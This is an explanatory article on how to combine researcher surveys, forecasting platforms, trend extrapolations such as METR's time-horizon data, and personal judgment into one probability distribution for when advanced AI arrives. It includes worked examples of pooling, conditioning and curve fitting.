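# Combining expert opinion, trend evidence and personal judgment into one forecast of when advanced AI arrives

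## What an arrival forecast is and what it is built from

An arrival forecast, usually called a timeline in the field, is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone, including the chance that it never does. The milestone may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for systems that do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or something narrower, such as the automation of programming. Academic researchers, hobbyist forecasters, company executives and modellers publish such forecasts. In late 2026 their central dates range from early 2027 to almost the end of the century, so anyone who wants a single forecast has to combine them.

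A single date is a poor substitute for a distribution because it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Two people may both name 2035, but one would be astonished by anything outside 2033 to 2037, while the other would not be surprised by 2028 or 2070. They should plan quite differently.

### Reading a distribution

Suppose that someone at the start of 2027 holds the following views about some milestone. The numbers are invented.

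| Period | Probability in each year | Probability in the whole period | Cumulative probability at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| 2029 | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| 2030 | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| 2031–2032 | 6% | 12% | 40% |
| 2033–2034 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 2% | 20% | 70% |
| 2045–2064 | 1% | 20% | 90% |
| 2065 or later | well under 1% | 2% | 92% |
| Never | – | 8% | – |

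The last column shows the cumulative probability that AI has reached the milestone by a given year. It is a running total of the column before it, and it levels off at 92% because the forecast includes an 8% probability that AI never reaches the milestone.

In the table, the cumulative probability reaches 50% at the end of 2034, which is the median. The mode, or most likely year, is 2029. The 10th percentile falls late in 2028 and the 90th at the end of 2064, so this person's 80% interval is about 36 years wide.

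The mode comes five years before the median because the distribution is skewed. Arrival cannot lie in the past, so the early probability is concentrated in a few years, while the late probability is spread over decades. Each year after 2029 is less likely than 2029, but there are many of them, so someone can correctly call 2029 "the most likely year" and still give an 80% probability to reaching the end of 2029 without the milestone. The mode is also fragile, since moving two points of probability from 2029 to 2030 shifts it by a year without changing the median.

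Published forecasts show the same gap between median and mode. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander puts 25% on AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but his modal scenario has it arriving in 2031. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, but the scenario kept 2027 because it was still his mode.

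In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project criticizes several newspapers for later comparing the old mode with newer figures of a different kind. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. Comparing that with the old mode, in mid-2027, suggests a delay of about three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028.

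The "never" row matters more than its size suggests. Raise it from 8% to 30%, shrink everything else in proportion, and the median moves from the end of 2034 to late 2042. The 90th percentile disappears altogether, since the curve now tops out at 70%. (An average date does not exist in either case, because "never" has no date to average, which is one reason why forecasters quote medians.)

Many published medians leave this row out. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median year of 2050 applies only if that happens. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an unconditional chance of about 40%. Similarly, the conditional 75% by 2065 becomes 60%, so the unconditional median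 lies between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because each answer is a median over different people.

### Where the numbers come from

Surveys of researchers have the longest record. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks either how likely HLMI is to arrive by given years or in which years that probability will reach given levels. Analysts turn each person's answers into a cumulative probability curve and combine the curves, for example by taking the median, which AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* favors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which the combined forecast put the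 chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

The newest round moves the 50% date to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The results appeared in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers analysed gave their answers in December 2024. Only about 10% of those invited responded. The sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find researchers to invite.

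In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would come. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% think it already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, 66% of respondents think AGI already exists or expect it by 2031. This doesn't mean that AGI has a 66% chance of arriving by then, because each respondent chose a single answer and none of them need hold that probability.

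Forecasting platforms and paid panels select for skill at forecasting, or at least interest in it. Anyone can submit a forecast on the public site Metaculus, which combines the submissions into one. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reports that the combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, based on nearly 2,000 responses. 80,000 Hours suspects that the participants are unusually keen on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruits a panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on political and economic questions) and reports their median answer.

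Company leaders rarely give a distribution. They name a year or a range in an interview, and the listener has to guess the probability and often the milestone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, put the range among leaders of the top laboratories and some other credible forecasters at one to four years. When Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer what the company meant, and settled on something close to the full automation of AI research. Other statements are too vague to use as forecasts. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" but gave no year, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Leaders also have products to sell, though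 Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found them only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other groups expected slower progress than occurred.

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a growth curve to a measured quantity, decides what level would amount to the milestone and reads off the date at which the curve reaches it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did this several times in November for what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They got mid-2028 by extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated.

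Both dates assume that the measured quantity stays connected to the milestone, an assumption critics challenge. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening.

Formal models add a theory of why the trend moves. The AI Futures Project's model represents how computing power and research effort produce progress, and how AI feeds back into that effort as it improves. One input is the amount of progress a milestone requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to set that level for an Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The first uses the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long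 a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The second uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the third uses revenue. The modellers run the model many times with randomly drawn parameters, and the resulting dates form the distribution.

For the November update, they kept only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a figure they inferred from a new report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The median date for SAR in those runs is February 2027. That date deserves some suspicion, because three months earlier even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

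Forecasters get base rates from the history of technology by looking at how long comparable cases took. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs. He halves this because AI has spread faster so far, which gives a median of 10 years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. To get a date from this duration, a forecaster also needs a forecast of when AI could do that 90%.

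| Kind of source | Milestone | Figure | When made | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 | Portfolio |
| The same survey | All occupations automatable | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 | Portfolio |
| Forecasting platform | AGI by four tests, including robotics | 50% by 2033 | February 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| Paid expert panel | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
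| Company leaders | AGI, seldom defined | Within one to four years | Early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Trend extrapolation | SAR | July 2027 to mid-2028 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Formal model | SAR | Median February 2027 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Base rate | From AI able to do 90% of knowledge work to AI doing half of it | Median 10 years | Undated | Astral Codex Ten |

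The dates in the column span 71 years, and their average would be meaningless. Much of the spread comes from differences between the milestones. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts put two that sound nearly alike 56 years apart. Some of the spread comes from the age of the forecasts, since the survey answers are almost two years older than the November figures. Part of it will remain, however, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions, as Sarma and colleagues note.

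### Impressions, models and beliefs

A person's independent impression is what they would believe from their own reading of the evidence, before deferring to anyone. Their all-things-considered forecast also accounts for other people's views and for the faults of their own models. The all-things-considered forecast is the better guide to action, but the independent impression is more useful to anyone pooling forecasts because it draws on evidence that the other sources may lack.

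Alexander is unusually open about relying on other forecasters. He writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, leaning towards the later dates of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, over Kokotajlo's. He says he also leaves room for very late dates, partly because some smart people believe in them. His 2034 forecast is therefore based largely on the AI Futures Project's, and a pool that weights both equally counts that group's reasoning nearly twice.

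A model's output is what would follow if the model were right. In April 2025, two versions of the AI Futures Project's earlier model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland had helped build the model, but his own estimate was 2030 because he thought the framework might be poor or missing something.

His corrections do not always go in the same direction. According to AI Futures Project, his median for AC in January 2026 was about 1.5 years later than the newer model's output. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out ways in which AI would speed up its own progress, such as automated hardware research. People who build a model together can also disagree with each other. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)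 gave Kokotajlo's median for AC as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030.

By November, the group's forecasters had all come to agree that SAR was likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, looked at the same METR report and the group's analysis of it, and put the chance somewhat under 50%. Listing "February 2027" in a table as the group's belief, or as what the METR report implies, leaves out the personal judgment these forecasters applied, which was not the same for all of them.

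### From sources to one forecast

The work goes in roughly this order, though in practice people loop back:

1. Restate the sources so that they concern the same milestone, under the same conditions, in the same form.
2. Turn any trend into a distribution of dates, with its uncertainty attached.
3. Choose a pooling rule, the formula that makes one distribution out of several.
4. Give each source a weight, and check how far the answer moves under other reasonable weights.
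5. Update on evidence that the sources had not seen, taking care not to count again what they had.
6. Compare the result with an independent impression written down beforehand, and adjust by hand where there is a reason that would survive being said aloud.
7. Report the distribution with its milestone, its date and the reasoning, so that somebody else can disagree with a particular step.

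## Putting unlike forecasts on the same footing

Averaging two forecasts makes sense only if they predict the same event under the same conditions and in the same form (a year, a probability or a whole probability curve). A mismatch in any of these can move a date by years, sometimes decades.

### The event

The AI Impacts surveys show how much wording matters, because they put two nearly identical questions to researchers from the same pool. The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is about tasks, while the one on full automation of labor (FAOL) is about occupations. FAOL is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions come with instructions to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

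An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or very soon after it. But in the 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

The survey's wording explicitly excludes deployment, so those 69 years don't measure how long businesses take to adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues imply something like that reading when they write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability.

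AI Impacts points out that the two question sets also differ in other ways. Respondents reached the FAOL question after a series of questions about particular occupations, which may have made them think of jobs that looked hard to automate. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Neither difference looks big enough to explain a gap of seven decades. The gap in the newest round is still 56 years, and Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why it is so large.

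There is a second wording effect inside each question. Half the respondents give years and the other half give probabilities, and the two halves answer differently. These are the median answers from 2023, before any processing:

| Milestone | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
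| FAOL | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For HLMI, survey respondents who were asked for years gave 2043 as the date with a 50% chance, while those asked for probabilities reached 50% in 2063. The published 2047 combines the two. Across the survey's milestones, the people who gave probabilities always forecast later dates, so a forecast from a source that asked only for years is not quite comparable with one from a source that asked only for probabilities.

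The 2023 survey's answers for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data for AI Impacts, treats them as answers to two wordings of one question and weights them equally. His merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that without a merged forecast, people will quote whichever figure suits them. Among 20 articles that cited the survey, he found seven that reported either result. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

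A merged median may fall where there are few respondents. Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100% in the FAOL curves for 2080 and 2100, so a merged median of 2073 describes few of them. Still, his worry about selective quotation is reasonable and applies to anyone building a pooled forecast. Someone who uses the HLMI date should also run the calculation with the merged date, and be ready to explain the choice if the answer changes much.

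Comparisons within the survey series are safer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The 50% date for HLMI went from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the round of December 2024. Changes in wording can't explain much of this shift. But the sample also changed, from two publication venues in the first two rounds to six in the later ones. For the newest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, some from people invited by mistake.

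The method of aggregation also calls for care. Up to 2023, the analysts combined the respondents' curves by taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year. Portfolio does not specify the rule used for the 2042 figure. The rule matters little for the 50% date, because Adamczewski got a very similar HLMI date when he took the median of the curves instead. It matters more for the 10% and 90% dates, because taking the median always produced a narrower distribution.

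The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is forecasting something else again, and its definition has more parts than the name "AGI" suggests.

| | HLMI | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of equivalent human labor |
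| What counts as arrival | Machines could do it | A system is on sale, and over half the panel agrees that AGI exists |

The panel's milestone is clearly easier in scope and cost. Its standard is higher, but machines that beat human workers at every task would presumably come close to meeting it. Yet the panel gives the later date, 2050 against 2042, and allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't come this century would make its date later still. The definitions therefore can't be the main reason for the gap. The two groups probably disagree about AI, and some of the panel may expect a delay before most of their colleagues agree that AGI has arrived. Adjusting one group's date for the difference in definitions would widen the gap, and nobody knows by how much.

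Even a careful source can be inconsistent about its milestone. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up describes it as a commercial system beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much more demanding than the 90th percentile. The wording to use is the one the panelists answered.

Some forecasts don't define an event that can be matched with those in other forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual survey of the field with predictions for the following year, and he says in the announcement of the latest edition that he returns to grade them (*The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich, 2026). The last of this year's nine predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, according to the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). Lee finds this odd because the report's predictions are graded strictly.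 Of last year's ten, two were graded right, five partly right and three wrong, on the principle that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them.

Benaich's prediction of "AGI 2027" could turn out true or false on the same facts, depending on how AGI is defined. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI already exists, so for them the prediction has come true. Under the panel's definition, it would be a bold claim. A forecaster who includes it in a pool has to supply a definition, so the forecast attributed to Benaich becomes partly the forecaster's own.

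### The conditions

Many forecasts hold only if something else happens, like the panel's median of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. Multiplying removes the condition for any year:

P(AGI by year y) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year y, if it comes before 2100)

The panel gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2050, on the condition that advanced AI arrives before 2100. It gives that condition an 80% chance, so its unconditional chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%. The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability multiplied by 80% reaches 50%, which requires a conditional probability of 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's 50% for 2050 and its 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the conditional one. The superforecasters' conditional median is 2047, and their unconditional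 chance of arrival by that year is also 40%. A forecaster who gives arrival before 2100 less than a 50% chance has no unconditional median this century, however early the conditional one is.

Medians taken across people do not multiply, and the error can be large. Suppose there are three panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
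| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 76% |

The median of the first column of probabilities is 80% and the median of the second is 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the panelists' actual forecasts for 2050 is 25%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead. Anyone with the individual responses can avoid this error by multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median. Without those responses, the figures support nothing more precise than "roughly 40%".

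Since 2026, the AI Futures Project has used a different condition, forecasting only the case in which progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters consider this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. The group had previously been unclear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody held AI back. Its supplementary materials implied the first, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed the second.

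That's a reasonable choice for a group that models technology, but a person who wants to know what will happen has to put the slowdown back:

P(arrival by y) = P(no slowdown) × P(by y, if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by y, if slowdown)

Suppose the technical forecast gives a 60% chance of advanced AI by the end of 2027, but there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would cut that 60% to 20%. The combined probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The forecast has changed from "probably by the end of 2027" to "probably later" without any change of view about the technology. The HLMI question assumes that no major disruption to science occurs, so answers to it need the same adjustment, though few people make it.

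Every forecast also depends on what its author knew at the time. In October 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2039, according to a review of timeline forecasts by Epoch AI, a research organisation. By the start of 2026, the period covered by that 10% had passed without AGI, at least as Metaculus defines it. A reader could remove that 10% and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.9 so that they total 100%. The median then moves to where the original curve reaches 55%, around 2043.

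The actual Metaculus forecast in February 2026 had a median of 2033. Removing the years that had already passed shifted the old forecast four years later, but the forecasters who had watched AI progress shifted theirs six years earlier. The rescaling is arithmetically correct, but it accounts only for the fact that AGI hasn't happened yet. A newer forecast from the same source is nearly always better than a rescaled old one.

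When no newer forecast exists, the old one has to be shown with its date. The researchers surveyed in December 2024, for instance, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an outstanding mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. The same researchers gave the HLMI date of 2042 at the same time, so that forecast is just as old.

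### The form

A pool needs a probability from every source for every year, and most sources supply two or three numbers. The usual remedy is to fit a curve. Analysts of the AI Impacts surveys use the gamma distribution, which covers only positive times and can have a long right tail. Its density at t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape and θ the scale. If k is above 1, the yearly probability rises to a peak and then declines. If k is 1 or less, it is highest at the very start and falls from there. Fitting means choosing k and θ so that the cumulative curve passes as close as possible to the stated points, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences in probability.

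A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly, but generally not three. Adamczewski found that curves fitted by squared error tend to fit two points well and the third badly, and in the bad cases the third was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Using log loss instead of squared error avoids the worst of these errors because it penalizes differences near 0% and 100% heavily. Curves with more parameters can pass through all three points.

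The pooled survey curve hardly moved when Adamczewski changed the penalty or the family of curves. Most of the individual fits were acceptable, though more than 15% were extremely poor. Atkinson found something similar with forecasts from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record. He fitted gamma curves to the members' individual forecasts and pooled them by a slightly different method. The result (28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100) was close to the team's own aggregate, a little higher in the near and far future and a little lower in between.

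A bad fit matters more when there is only one forecaster, because there are no other curves to average it with. The writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution) at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. For its 2023 review, Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the 2060 and 2100 figures and ignored the 2036 figure. The curve gave a 24% chance by 2030.

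The 24% follows from the shape of the gamma curve. Counting from 2022, the curve through Karnofsky's two later points has a shape parameter k of about 0.5 and a scale of about 167 years. His probability rises only from 50% to 67% over 40 years, which requires a very long tail. A gamma curve with a median of 38 years can have a tail that long only if it also puts a lot of probability near the start. Fitting the curve therefore turns his doubt that AI will arrive by the end of the century into a high chance that it arrives almost immediately. The same curve gives about 32% by 2036.

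Other curves do at least as well with his words, taking "more than 10%" as exactly 10%:

| Curve, counted from 2022 | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma through the 2060 and 2100 points | 24% | 32% | 50% | 67% |
| Gamma through the 2036 and 2060 points | 3% | 10% | 50% | 89% |
| Straight lines between all three points | 6% | 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Gamma through all three, with about a 32% chance of "never" | 2–3% | 10% | 50% | 67% |

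Strictly speaking, 32% is "more than 10%", so Epoch's curve doesn't contradict him. But people who believe something is about one-third likely don't normally describe it that way. The last row shows that much of the problem was the missing "never": a gamma curve always climbs to 100% in the end, and once a share of the probability is free to stay out, the early bulge disappears. (Karnofsky did not say that there was a 32% chance of "never". It also stands in for arrival centuries from now.)

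Epoch warned readers that the fit would probably miss important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs, and it named the point it had left out. But its summary table still lists the 24% next to figures that other forecasters actually gave, and more people will see the table than the notes. Epoch's staff gave Karnofsky a weight of 12%, so in a simple weighted average, replacing 24% with 3% would lower the pooled chance for 2030 by about two and a half percentage points.

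A few habits prevent most of this. One is to fit all the stated points, and to change the curve if it can't reach them. Another is to include a probability of "never" unless the source has ruled it out. It also helps to check what the curve gives for years the source didn't mention, particularly the next five. Values between stated points deserve much more confidence than values beyond them. If two reasonable curves give 3% and 24% for the year that matters, the source has no usable forecast for that year and is better left out of that part of the pool.

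### When no conversion is defensible

When forecasts cover different events and nobody can say how much the events differ, one option is to settle for a logical bound. If milestone A cannot arrive without milestone B, then B is at least as likely as A by any given year. Karnofsky did something similar when he used technical reports on transformative AI to forecast PASTA, his term for AI that automates the work of advancing science and technology. He accepted that the reports' probabilities would be underestimates for PASTA but did not consider this a major issue. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* argues that this needs justification, because the gap could matter a great deal if PASTA comes much sooner. The criticism is fair. A lower bound is useful, but averaging it with other people's best estimates pulls the combined forecast towards a number that its own author thinks is too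 low.

Another option is to add a lag between the milestones, with its own uncertainty. A common shortcut is to add the median lag to the median date of the earlier milestone, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose milestone A has a 20% chance of arriving at the end of 2027, 30% at the end of 2028, 20% at the end of 2029 and 30% after 2030. Milestone B has a 30% chance of following one year after A, 30% two years after and 40% ten years after. The median date for A is the end of 2028 and the median lag is two years, so the shortcut gives B a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, whereas combining the full distributions gives 36%.

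The full calculation considers each year in which A might arrive. If A arrives in 2027, B arrives by 2030 as long as the lag is three years or less, which has a probability of 60%. The probability is also 60% if A arrives in 2028, but it falls to 30% if A arrives in 2029, because only the one-year lag is short enough. The total is 0.2 × 60% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 36%. Much of the difference comes from the long lags, which the shortcut ignores.

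This calculation assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when A arrives, but it may well. If A comes early because AI research is going unusually well, B may follow quickly for the same reason. A forecaster who believes that should use one set of lags for early arrivals of A and another for late ones.

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project used an explicit lag between Automated Coder and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's model supplied a distribution for this lag, but he thought it left out automated hardware research, which would make very long lags unlikely, and unknown bottlenecks, which would make very short ones unlikely. So in each run of the model he capped the lag at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, and in a quarter of the runs he also imposed a minimum of six months. The numbers are guesses,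 but because they are stated, a reader who thinks ten years is too short a cap can change it and see how the forecast changes.

The lag between two milestones has to be estimated by an argument about the milestones themselves, not by subtracting one survey median from another. Subtracting the medians for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) would put an implausible 56 years between machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job.

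If uncertainty about the lag between two milestones determines most of the answer, a forecaster should keep the forecasts separate. Automated Coder concerns software engineering inside an AI company, while HLMI includes every physical task that people do for a living. A forecaster can give a distribution for each, using different sources, and most decisions depend more on one than the other. Converting both into "AGI" first would produce a single date based mainly on a guess about robots.

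## Turning a trend into a distribution of dates

A trend is a rate of growth, so forecasters must convert it into probabilities for dates before they can pool it with other forecasts. The arithmetic is short, and nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs.

### The basic calculation

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, then

time to arrival = doubling time × log2(threshold / present level)

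The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. Growing from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, so with a doubling time of 5 months the wait is 15 months.

Forecasters have most often derived a distribution of dates from the trend in time horizons, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded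 on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

In March 2026 METR got a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is a lower bound at the edge of the test suite, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Taking 16 hours as the present level anyway, and a working month or a working year as the threshold, the formula gives these dates:

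| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 13.5 months: April 2027 | 24 months: March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months: July 2028 | 49 months: April 2030 |

A factor-of-two error in the threshold or the present level shifts the date by one doubling time. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table comes 4 or 7 months sooner. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the whole wait proportionally. A doubling time of 7 months instead of 4 delays a horizon of one working year by 21 months.

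The 16-hour figure is also getting old. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These measurements include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone repeating the calculation for practical use should start from the newer measurements.

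### Which stretch of the trend to fit

The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported three values, which give the following dates from the same 16-hour start:

| Models included | Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
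| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

(METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, although it is nearer six and a half. The rounding alone delays the working year by four months.)

The projected date when AI can do tasks that take a person a working year shifts by two years depending on which period the trend is fitted to. Statistical uncertainty within one period has a smaller effect. For the fit since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which shifts the date by about a year. A forecaster who quotes only that interval leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

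The tasks matter too. METR's older suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024, against 89 with the newer one, because the change of tasks lowered the scores of some old models and raised those of some recent ones. That is worth another four or five months on the working year. And of the 31 tasks in the newer suite that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five. The other times are estimates, at exactly the end of the scale that now matters. (METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so the January values are no longer exact.)

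Extrapolating from a long fit assumes that the recent acceleration is temporary, while extrapolating from a short one assumes that it will last. Choosing between them requires a view on what caused the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers could increase that share quickly while it was small, but it can't exceed the whole budget. By contrast, in April 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend.

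A forecaster could also draw the doubling time from a range between the estimates from the long and short fits. This seems better than choosing one fit, unless the forecaster has good evidence about why they differ.

### What the threshold should be

Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to the automation of programming, and Lifland and colleagues say it isn't clear that any finite value would. AI Futures Project reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he requires for an Automated Coder (AC) from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, so at 4 months per doubling this change brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved by about a year and a half in that update, so about a third of the shift came from changing the requirement.

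The threshold includes reliability as well as task length. Naam reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore adds two doublings, which take 8 months on the fast trend and 14 on the slow one. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the stricter standard delays the date without changing the slope.

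METR's human times are for people new to the task, such as contractors, and METR says that a professional who already knows the project would often be quicker. An AI that can do a "one-month task" in METR's sense may therefore be doing what a regular employee does in a week.

### The shape of the curve

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the working year arrives after 21 months instead of 28. If each later one takes 10% more time than the one before, the working year arrives after 38 months.

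Past data give only limited help in choosing a curve. METR found in March 2025 that a steady exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because fitting only the left side of an S makes the estimated ceiling very sensitive to small differences in the data. That is a good reason to leave a ceiling off the chart, but weaker evidence that no ceiling exists.

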